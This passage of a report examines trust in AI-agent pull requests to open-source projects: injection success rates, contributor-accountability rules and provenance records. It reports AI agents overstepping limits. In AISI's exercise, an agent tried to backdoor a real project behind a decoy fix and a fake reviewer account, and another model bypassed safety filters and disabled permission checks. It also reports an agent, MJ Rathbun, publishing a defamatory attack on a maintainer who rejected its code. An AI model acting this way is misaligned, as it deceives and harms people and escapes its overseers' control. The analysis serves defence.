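| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

These models are older than the current ones, and each percentage appears to come from roughly 40 runs. The setting is also hard because an agent is supposed to act on configuration and test files, which makes it especially difficult to separate instructions from data.

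When agents ran tests using GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded about four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so knowing which model wrote a change isn't enough to judge how exposed it was to attack. Agents also seldom raised an alert while running tests, so an honest operator could easily submit the result without knowing about the attack. The operator's phrasing may matter too. In Codex with GPT-5.4, attacks on the environment task succeeded 17.5% of the time after a terse request and 37.5% after a vague one full of typos, though chance could explain some of that gap.

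Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five models, using simulated tools to prevent damage. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied fully or partly with eight of the attacks (19%). None of the models complied when the researchers removed the hidden comments. Projects tend to choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, and attackers target these agents most often.

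Zero out of 43 is encouraging, but if the attacks are treated as a random sample, the real failure rate could still be up to about 7%. The researchers also judged only each model's first response, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that unfold over many steps, such as hiding a cheat in a new feature.

### What a small rate adds up to

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of obeying each piece of hostile text it reads, and that each occasion is independent. The chance that it obeys at least once in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the two coding rates from Anthropic's test are read as chances per attempt, they give:

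| Pieces of hostile text | Opus 4.8 (2.09% each) | Fable 5 (0.41% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 4% |
| 100 | 88% | 34% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The formula probably overstates the risk, because in some situations every attempt fails. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

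An agent's risk of being hijacked depends as much on how common attacks are as on how often they succeed. At the frequency Nakibly and Babo measured, an agent that read 10,000 ordinary GitHub items would have about a 0.3% chance of encountering a hidden attack. If it had a 0.41% chance of obeying that attack, its overall risk of being hijacked while reading those items would be around one in 80,000.

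That average understates the risk to a project that an attacker has singled out. The repository for Google's Gemini command-line tool received four of the 43 attacks in less than six months. An agent that obeyed 0.41% of such attacks would have a 1.6% chance of obeying at least one of the four. The chance would be more than 50% at GPT-5.6 Luna's rate.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody has tampered with what it reads. In the simplest case, it misreads the task. An operator who asks an agent to "get the date tests passing" wants correct dates, but the agent may delete the failing test. More worryingly, the agent may understand the goal but pursue it by means the operator would never have allowed.

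The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this happen in July 2026, during an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks (*Incident Report*, 2026). In ten of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single agent was responsible for most of those 17.

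That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which SC Media identifies as myNetwork. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent came to the project by coincidence, because the repository's name fitted the exercise's theme and a developer's email domain matched an entry on the agent's machine. The agent wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the simulated network. Its pull request included a working bug fix as cover, and it used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The attempt failed after 34 hours of effort because a bystander examined the code and warned the maintainer, who rejected it.

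AISI did not want to harm anyone, and no outsider had planted instructions for the agent, which was still working on the task AISI had given it. Bruce Schneier calls this sort of thing "genie behavior" (Schneier 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). Nobody had a motive for an attack here, which undermines a maintainer's common reassurance that nobody could have a motive to attack their particular project.

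AISI ran these tests under unusual conditions. It had switched off the developers' safety filters, allowed open internet access, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real. The rate of ten runs in 122 therefore does not show how often a coding agent would do this while fixing dates.

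Milder versions occur in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In other cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic says all these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task rather than an independent goal. That rate could still mean up to 100 cases in a million completions, and monitoring may miss some.

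### People get fooled too

None of these studies tried the same attacks on people, so they don't show that agents are easier to fool than people in general. People are also deceived, as xz's maintainer was, and attackers can bribe or impersonate them. Agents can't be bribed with money, and in Nakibly and Babo's replay, Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the injection in 24 of 43 cases, which a tired volunteer might not match.

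To turn an honest developer against her own project, an attacker usually has to persuade her, and she may grow suspicious or mention the odd request to a colleague. By contrast, an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't remember earlier attempts to deceive it. The same text can also work on every copy of a model, so an attacker can refine it in private and then use it on many projects at once. And because the text can be invisible on the page, the agent's operator may have no chance to notice it. Knowing a developer well gives a reviewer some protection, since the developer would probably behave differently if someone were pressuring her, but knowing an agent's operator well gives much less protection against a hijacked agent.

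### Whether better models solve the problem

There is now more reason for optimism about prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If this trend continues, prompt injection could become a minor risk for projects that use the best models.

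But progress has not been steady. The blog cozypet points out that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on another Gray Swan benchmark, with attackers succeeding within 100 attempts 9.6% of the time, up from 6.0%. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 resists injections well but accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation, such as a forged note from a "maintainer", somewhat more readily than Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fell for injections typed directly into a chat but did so more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how a coding agent receives bug reports. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

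A better model also helps a reviewer only if the reviewer knows the operator used one, and reviewers often don't know which model produced a stranger's pull request. Even an agent that resists injection can choose a forbidden shortcut by itself.

### What an operator's good faith is worth

Suppose that 25 of 10,000 agent-written pull requests contain something a reviewer would call sabotage if a person had written it. In ten, the operator wanted it there. In another ten, the agent followed instructions in a stranger's text, and in five it took an unauthorised shortcut. If the reviewer could exclude every dishonest operator, 15 of the 25 harmful changes would remain. Among changes that people write by hand, excluding dishonest authors would remove nearly all the sabotage. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real proportions, but an operator's good faith must rule out less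 harm when the agent can introduce harm the operator never wanted.

A reviewer can still infer that an honest operator did not ask for a backdoor, will probably say truthfully what the agent was working from, and is likely to help if something goes wrong. But even an honest operator can't vouch for code they haven't read.

If the operator has read and understood the whole change, their good faith regains much of its usual value as a trust signal, because an honest person would have removed any sabotage they noticed. A reviewer therefore has reason to skip checking an agent's change for sabotage only to the extent that they believe an honest and competent person has already done so. This check matters most when the agent worked from text that strangers could write. If a leap-year fix began with a public bug report, the installation script is worth checking even when the fix comes from a trusted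 colleague's account.

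## Accountability and who answers for a change

Suppose a maintainer merges the leap-year fix and the next release starts rejecting valid dates. She needs someone to explain what the fix was supposed to do and someone to repair it. She may also want whoever submitted it to bear some of the cost, so that they take more care next time. People use the word "accountability" for all of these, although an author can offer one without the others:

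- **Answerability** means that someone can explain the change and give reasons for it.
- **Liability to sanction** means that someone loses something if the change is bad.
- **Maintenance** means that someone will fix the change later.

A contractor who has moved to another job may still be able to explain her old code, but she has little to lose if it fails and no plans to repair it. Reviewers seem to care about more than whether someone can explain the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues found that respondents' willingness to review an AI-authored pull request depended partly on whether an identifiable person would own the code after the merge.

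### How people answer for their code

A developer who writes a leap-year fix by hand has to decide how to treat the year 1900, so she can usually explain her decision. Glyph's *What Is Code Review For?* describes review as a social activity in which reviewers choose what to focus on partly based on a colleague's experience and expertise, and concludes that nobody can rely on code review to inspect the output of language models because they are not social actors. That conclusion seems too strong, since reviewers do find faults in agents' code. But a reviewer who explains the leap-year rule for century years to a colleague probably won't have to do it again, while an agent may need the same correction next week.

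Sanctions in open source are mostly informal. Someone whose changes keep breaking things loses goodwill, then perhaps merge rights, and in bad cases the project bans them. Suppose checking a fix takes half an hour and cuts the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 5%. If an author would spend ten hours on apologies and repairs after a fault, the check saves her an hour and a half on average, so even a selfish author would do it. If the project could trace only one fault in ten to a person, the check would save her just nine minutes on average, and a selfish author would skip it.

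A project can sometimes punish a group when contributors' names don't help it hold individuals accountable. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false names to send deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers, to study whether reviewers would catch them. In April 2021, a student in the same research group sent more patches that maintainers considered useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, then announced that he would reject all future contributions from the university and remove its earlier ones.

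Banning only the false names would not have hurt the researchers, who could discard them. The university could not discard its own name, so when it was banned, it suspended the research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers re-examined 435 of the university's earlier changes, found 349 of them sound, and identified 39 that still needed fixing. The ban therefore fell largely on people who had done good work. That was unfair to them, but it was also much of the reason the ban worked, because the university wanted to protect them and had authority over the people responsible.

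Even human contributors maintain their code less dependably than reviewers might hope. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.73% of the commits. A project that merges a stranger's fix should usually expect to maintain it without the contributor's help. Most code, however, comes from people who stay long enough to repair it.

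### When the agent has its own account

An agent can often explain code well, including code it did not write. But it may be unable to report why it made a particular choice in an earlier session, because a new session may have no record of the old one. Without that record, it can only infer a plausible reason from the finished code. Some questions also need a person to answer them, such as whether anyone uses the library with dates before 1900.

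An agent has nothing of its own to lose, and its operator can often replace a banned account easily. A penalty therefore deters carelessness only if it affects the operator, or possibly the company that developed the model.

Agents may do better than people at maintenance. A person who fixed a bug in 2026 may have lost interest by 2028, but the project's maintainers could ask any capable agent to repair the code, whoever wrote it, so it matters less whether the original author returns. Someone still has to notice the problem, decide what the code should do and review the repair. If the agent's operator is absent, that work falls to the project.

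### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent's account attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code, and nobody could find out who was running the account. Shambaugh, who describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Because of low-quality contributions from coding agents, matplotlib already required any new code to have a human in the loop who could demonstrate that they understood the change.

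The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It opened a pull request for what Willison (2026) calls a minor potential performance improvement, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy tasks that help newcomers learn. Shambaugh closed the pull request, an action he considered routine. His explanation, quoted in Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, began with what the agent's website said about it. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, he added that the project would not have merged the code anyway.

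The agent then attacked Shambaugh on its blog in a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and of protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, the agent had searched his contribution history for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

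The post also argued that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. But matplotlib's rule required that a person understand the change and be able to discuss it. The task was also meant to teach a newcomer, and merging the agent's code would have removed that opportunity.

Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is "in theory" responsible for what it does. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people had installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so no company could simply switch it off. Shambaugh publicly asked its operator to come forward and, because anyone could claim to be that person, to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

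In a later Shamblog post, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but acknowledges that someone could have told it earlier to retaliate.

The agent also posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible. It argued that an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and deserved little weight. The agent also overlooked the obvious remedy of turning it off.

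### The operator comes forward

The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator said the agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, with scheduled jobs for finding projects, writing code and opening pull requests. The operator also said they switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

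The operator called the project a "social experiment" and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. They handled day-to-day supervision mostly through short messages such as "Respond how you want." The operator says they told the agent to act more professionally after it reported negative feedback. They left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down." It contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of the lines. So even after coming forward, the operator could only partly explain the agent's behaviour.

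Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote and published the attack on its own. He puts the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%, according to Slashdot's summary of his fourth post. He also argues that exactly how autonomous the agent was matters little to the rest of the world, because either way someone has shown that personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace.

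The operator apologised only to the extent that the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The operator was anonymous, so the apology put little of their reputation at risk. But Shambaugh had made his decision under his real name, and The Decoder reports that roughly a quarter of commenters on the controversy sided with the agent. Normally a contributor risks their reputation by submitting code, and the reviewer risks much less. Here the reviewer risked much more, which could make maintainers reluctant to reject an agent's work.

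The kernel maintainers' response to the University of Minnesota would be hard to copy in a case like this, because Matplotlib's maintainers knew of no employer or university to hold responsible. Banning all work from one model would punish many careful operators, and this operator was already using several models. Shambaugh instead calls for rules that identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable, and that platforms must enforce. These rules would help against careless operators, but a determined one could probably still hide behind borrowed or stolen accounts.

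### When a person submits an agent's work

Ars Technica's article about the matplotlib incident contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. This second mistake turned out differently from the first. The publication admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. The publication's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. In a third post, Shambaugh describes this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to repair.

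AI output caused the damage in both cases, but an identifiable person stood behind it only in the Ars Technica case. The same distinction should apply to code. If a developer submits an agent's leap-year fix under her own well-known name, she has about as much to lose from a fault as if she had typed the fix herself. This assumes the project holds her to the same standard and does not accept "the agent did it" as an excuse.

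She may be less able to explain the fix than if she had written it herself. If she read the code and worked through the century rule, she can answer a reviewer's questions about it. Otherwise, she can only pass them to the agent, which the reviewer could have asked directly. Whether she will maintain the fix depends mostly on whether she uses the library, as it did before AI.

### What a sign-off certifies

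Many projects already had a formal way to attach a person's name to a change. The Linux kernel and others use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement introduced in 2004. A contributor accepts it by adding a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by their name and email address. The line certifies that at least one of these is true:

- The contributor created the change, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
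- The change builds on earlier work whose licence, as far as the contributor knows, allows this use.
- Another person who certified one of these things gave the contributor the change, and the contributor has not modified it.

The contributor also agrees that the project may keep a permanent public record of the sign-off. The certificate does not cover whether the code works, whether anyone tested it or who will repair it. When people treat a sign-off as a general promise to take responsibility for the code, that expectation comes from the project's customs and other rules.

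Agent-written code fits the certificate awkwardly. It is debatable whether the operator "created" the change, and an agent isn't another person who can certify it. A model may also reproduce licensed code without the operator recognising it. To address this, the kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants sets considerably more requirements than the certificate does. An agent must not add a sign-off. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licensing rules, sign it and take full responsibility. The submission should also include an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and model version.

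QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, uses the same certificate but reached the opposite conclusion. Its policy is to decline any contribution believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. The main reason is that the copyright and licence status of such content is unsettled, so a contributor can't confidently certify a right to submit it. Better agents would not solve this problem, though clearer law might. A contributor who understands every line of an AI-written fix would still break the rule by submitting it.

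LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tools they like, but they must read and review everything the tools generate before asking anyone else to. They must also be able to answer questions during review, and they remain fully accountable as the authors. The policy bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval. An operator like MJ Rathbun's would break these rules even if the code were good.

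### What most AI policies require

QEMU's position is unusual. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories, and most of those policies allowed AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) later extended the search to 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281 policies.

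| | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI | 78% | 83.3% |
| Oppose AI | 22% discourage it | 14.9% forbid it in code |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% require a high level |
| Make the human contributor accountable | Not counted | 43.4% |

The two columns don't show a trend very reliably, because the samples and some of the categories differ. Both studies contradict the impression that open source projects are moving to exclude AI. Most projects have no written rule, though. The larger search found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, or about 12%.

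More policies require a person to be closely involved than state that the person is accountable. Some projects may think accountability is implied. But involvement can mean anything from reading every line to running the tests once, so a contributor who only ran the tests could reasonably claim to have followed the rule. None of the six features Hora and colleagues classified deals specifically with who will maintain the code later.

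*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) studied why projects write these policies. Projects want to preserve accountability, protect maintainers' limited attention, keep review discussions meaningful and leave newcomers a way to learn. They also have legal and quality concerns. Matplotlib's rejection of the agent served several of these aims, which may be why Shambaugh saw it as routine.

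Projects' rules also conflict. Some require an "Assisted-by" line, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add automatically. Where policies specify what to disclose, 46% of the requirements cover how the contributor used AI, and 32.8% cover the agent's name. Only 13% cover how much the contributor used AI, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs to know to judge whether the submitter can answer for the code.

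Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026. Projects have already revised about half of the 92, in some cases to make enforcement of human accountability clearer.

### Whether the policies change anything

Some early evidence suggests that policies affect behaviour. *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026), cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer interaction during review. Adopting a policy was also associated with differences in code quality.

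This association doesn't show that the policies caused the changes. A project may write a policy because AI contributions are surging, and the surge itself could produce more disclosure and discussion. The project may also recruit more reviewers at the same time. More disclosure is the most plausible direct effect of the policies, since many of them require it. But people could be labeling their AI work without checking it any better, and the longer discussions may be partly arguments about the label.

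A policy can also make a person formally responsible without helping anyone find that person. Matplotlib's rule gave Shambaugh a clear reason to close the pull request without debating it, but it didn't help him find anyone to complain to about the attack. Fedora's council approved a policy on AI-assisted contributions in October 2025, and Rahman and colleagues list it among those that make the human contributor responsible. When an agent disrupted Fedora's bug tracker the following May, the account's owner said that an intruder had been using his credentials, in which case the policy held the wrong person responsible.

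### Whether a signer only absorbs the blame

Critics of sign-off rules can argue that they give a project someone to blame without making its code safer. Madeleine Clare Elish described the general problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

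One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light led operators to think a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. A developer who signs a 2,000-line change because her agent reported that all the tests passed is in a somewhat similar position, since the report may be wrong and she may be unable to tell.

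*Who is accountable when no one understands?* (E. M. M., 2026) describes an imaginary worker called Bob who is fast, confident and very capable, but accountable for none of his work. Bob could rewrite a company's entire codebase if asked, and whoever signed for the result would be answering for code they had not written and might not understand. As agents take on longer tasks, more signers will be in this position, and the threat of heavier penalties won't make them better at finding subtle faults.

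The main reply is that a signer usually controls how much she signs. Suppose an agent produces 100 changes a week and each takes half an hour to check, for a total of 50 hours. An operator with 40 hours can check 80 and hold back the other 20, or ask the agent for fewer and simpler changes. She has a reason to do this if she expects to lose something when a change fails. Elish's concern is with people who have limited control, but MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent on any of the six days after the attack.

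This reply works well for volunteers, who can always decline to submit, but much less well for an employee whose manager expects her to approve all 100 changes. She can't slow the agent down, so blaming her for a missed fault would be a clear case of what Elish describes. Whoever set the pace should then bear most of the responsibility.

Signers can be useful even when they can't find every fault. They can say where the task came from, test the change in their own software, help undo it and answer an email when something breaks. The objection is therefore weaker against rules that require a contact or a future maintainer than against rules that treat a signature as proof of careful review. Treating a signature as proof can even do harm if it leads a reviewer to skip a check that the signer never made.

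Another option is to put more responsibility on the companies that develop the models. They know more than any single operator about how their models fail, and could spread the cost of failures across many customers. But they didn't choose the task or decide to submit the result, and an operator running a freely downloaded model may have no vendor to share the blame. It seems more reasonable to split liability, with developers responsible for defects in their models and operators for what they submit, although it would often be hard to establish which of them caused a particular fault.

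Projects that require signatures can at least check whether the signer could have read the changes, as a signature implies. Someone who signs thirty 2,000-line changes in a day has not read them, though the signer of a single 20-line date fix may well have.

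## What projects and companies use in place of these signals

Even when a project requires signatures, one signer can submit more changes than a maintainer has time to read. Many projects therefore limit who may submit code and how much, or ask for a record of how someone produced it. Companies also have to decide whether the person who gave an agent its task may approve the result.

### Limits on submissions

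In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described two new settings. Maintainers could restrict pull requests to collaborators, the people a project has already admitted, or turn pull requests off. In June, GitHub announced a milder option in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Projects can now cap how many pull requests each outsider has open at once. Drafts don't count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, an organisation has been able to apply one cap to all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

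A cap on pull requests partly restores the burden that effort used to impose. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, and that contributors with few slots have to choose which changes most deserve review. This meets Spence's condition fairly well, because the burden falls mainly on people who send a lot. A cap of two doesn't affect a developer with one leap-year fix, but an operator with 30 changes has to hold back 28.

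The cap limits how many pull requests a contributor can have open at once, so an operator allowed only one can still send four a day if the project closes bad submissions within six hours. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from submitting to hundreds of others. Kai Gritun opened barely more than one pull request per repository, so a cap would hardly have affected it.

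GitHub's design for automatic exemptions brings back some of the old signals. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) lists account age, earlier merges in the same repository and organisation status. As earlier cases showed, an agent can work under an old account with a good history. But the signals matter less here, because a wrongly exempted account can submit more but still gets the same review. According to Choinière's *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026), the mapping software project GRASS left its exemption list empty, partly so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

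Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits address the volume of contributions but not trust. The malicious releases in the xz attack and in Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading attack on software packages, came from developer accounts that projects already trusted, so no cap on outsiders would have stopped them. Chiang thinks projects still need more reviewers and more careful control over who holds which permissions.

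### Vouching for contributors

Mitchell Hashimoto, who runs the terminal program Ghostty, released a stricter system called Vouch in February 2026. Willison reported at its launch that people can't contribute to a project using Vouch until someone in the project has vouched for them. Vouch keeps the approved usernames in a text file. A collaborator adds a person by writing "vouch" in a comment, or blocks one by writing "denounce". An automated check can close pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. Each project decides whom to vouch for, and Hashimoto still calls the system experimental.

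Hashimoto built Vouch because AI tools had removed the filter that effort used to provide. Vouch replaces that filter with a trusted person's judgement. It also makes names that are easy to create less useful, because a banned contributor who returns under a new one still has to persuade someone to vouch for them.

A vouch covers a person, who may later hand the account to an agent. Jia Tan would almost certainly have earned one. The check also lets bots through automatically, and several coding agents submit pull requests from bot accounts, so they may skip a check that human newcomers have to pass. This matters less with Copilot because, according to GitHub, it responds only to comments from people with write access.

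Projects can read each other's lists, so known contributors don't have to start again at each project, and a project can see whether a contributor has been denounced elsewhere. Sharing lists also spreads mistakes. Suppose ten projects accept each other's vouches, and each independently has a 1% chance of mistakenly vouching for an attacker. If the attacker approaches all ten, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one will vouch for them, and all ten will then accept that vouch.

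Maintainers seem hesitant about this approach. The survey in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* asked 229 practitioners which measures they were likely to adopt:

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and checks | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Asking contributors to show they understand the change | 67% |
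| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Requiring a stated plan or permission before review | 62% |
| Flagging risky submissions by account age, size or timing | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Verified identity or endorsement | 39% |

Most of the popular measures take little effort and use tools a project already has. Vouching requires a maintainer to spend time on every new person before anyone has read any of their code.

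Ghostty's earlier rule shows how a personal approach can work. In January, the project began accepting AI-assisted pull requests only for issues its maintainers had already accepted. *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), a post from Continue, which makes AI coding tools, describes someone who didn't know Ghostty's programming language but used AI to trace the causes of crashes. This person explained this in the project's chat and asked whether the maintainers wanted the reports. The reports led to fixes for four real crashes. A person can introduce themselves to one project in a few minutes but would need much longer to do so for a hundred, although an agent can also write chat messages.

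### Projects that refuse outside code

The drawing-software project tldraw automatically closes pull requests from outsiders. Steve Ruiz of tldraw argues that reviewing outside work was worthwhile when code was hard to write and poor work was easy to spot. He thinks outside code probably has negative value if neither is still true.

Flue, a framework for building agents, also closes every outside pull request but keeps the idea behind it, turning bug fixes into issues and new features into discussions (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). Projects of this kind then have their own agents write the code. The leap-year developer would in effect be sending a good bug report, and it would matter little whether she or an agent had written her patch.

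This arrangement provides the lasting identity and stable disposition that a stranger's agent lacks. In a video that MacManus quotes, Lars Grammel, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, said that a team comes to trust a particular agent configuration after it has repeatedly fixed one category of bug. The team controls the model, the instructions and the tools, so it knows when any of them changes and can test again, whereas an outsider's merge count doesn't show whether the agent's setup has changed.

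The project and its agents still have to read text from strangers. Turning a pull request into an issue removes the stranger's code but not any instructions hidden in the description. The project also pays for the computing its agents use. By contrast, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, describes the work of outsiders' agents as "basically somebody else paying for your compute".

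AutoGPT therefore stays open and relies on checks, which Tindle describes in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* Pull requests have to follow a template and meet test coverage thresholds. The template's request for a test plan leads agents to load instructions for starting the program and trying the change, so an agent filling in the template ends up running the code. Tindle says the project now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but a person still has to turn down working ones that don't fit its plans.

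AutoGPT also requires contributors to sign a licence agreement through a browser login, and closes pull requests if the agreement is still unsigned after a week. The post calls this a human detector because agents are currently bad at such logins. The check will stop working once agents improve, and even now it shows only that a person signed a form, not that they read the code.

### Vercel's agents for the AI SDK

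Vercel has described its system in more detail than most. Its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has over 20 million downloads a week. By late June 2026, it had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) explains how the company built agents to process these issues and pull requests, each with one narrow job such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix.

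In July, a user asked for a way to block chosen websites in the toolkit's web search. The agents and one engineer handled the request in these steps:

1. One agent classified the request as a feature.
2. Another wrote a small program to confirm that the feature was missing, and drafted a specification.
3. A third wrote the code and ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked to check that it worked.
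4. A review agent rated the risks as low or absent and approved the change.
5. Grammel read the evidence and the code, then merged the change.

The evidence helps the human reviewer decide how closely to read a change, as an author's reputation used to. The review can range from a glance at a documentation fix to a deep review of a new public interface. The evidence is also better than a claim of testing because a reviewer can rerun the search.

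After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests merged each week. They accounted for over 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell about 17%, from a peak of 1,022 to 844 by early August, and open bugs fell by roughly a quarter. These are a company's own figures for a system that runs on products it sells. They measure throughput, and Grammel and Dodds don't report how often the merged changes later needed repair. The results therefore show that a small team can get through more work this way, but not that the work is as good.

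### Records of how a change was made

A provenance record shows which model produced a change, who directed the model, and what checks were done. A reviewer could use the record to look up how that model version performs and to judge how carefully the operator instructed the model.

The simplest record is a line in the commit message that names the agent as a co-author. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) counted how often each agent's pull requests contained one:

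| Agent | Pull requests with the line | Merged, with the line | Merged, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Jules | 3.3% | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| Claude Code | 78.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Cursor | 84.6% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Copilot | 89.8% | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| Devin | 95.7% | 56.2% | 29.4% |

Whether the line appears depends mostly on the product, so its absence is poor evidence that a person wrote the code. The merge rates are also poor evidence that projects penalize disclosure. Across all agents, projects merged 55.6% of pull requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it, but Codex produced about half of the pull requests, almost never adds the line and has a high merge rate. Without Codex, the merge rate is 23.7 percentage points higher for pull requests with the line.

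Anyone can delete such a line or write a false one. In its post, Continue presents a demonstration tool, Leeroy, that copies the model's name and the operator's prompts into each commit, but acknowledges that users can still lie. Voluntary records are also likely to be missing where reviewers most want them, since contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests flagged by maintainers in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*.

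Hashimoto would prefer a record that the agent itself attests to. In the version Continue describes, the AI provider would sign a statement that particular code came from particular prompts. The provider would sign with a secret key that only it holds, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The check would fail if the operator later changed even one word of the prompts. A link to the session on the provider's site would serve much the same purpose for readers who trust the provider. In January, Continue thought a full system was years away.

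A signed record would answer the question of which model wrote the code much better than a commit note does. It would leave other questions open:

- It could show that the operator typed "fix the leap-year bug" and accepted the first answer, but not whether she then spent an hour reading it.
- She could run the agent five times and attach the session that looks most careful.
- If she corrected the code by hand, it would no longer match the record, and a reviewer would have to work out whether the difference was an improvement.
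- Someone who runs a freely downloaded model may have no provider to sign anything.

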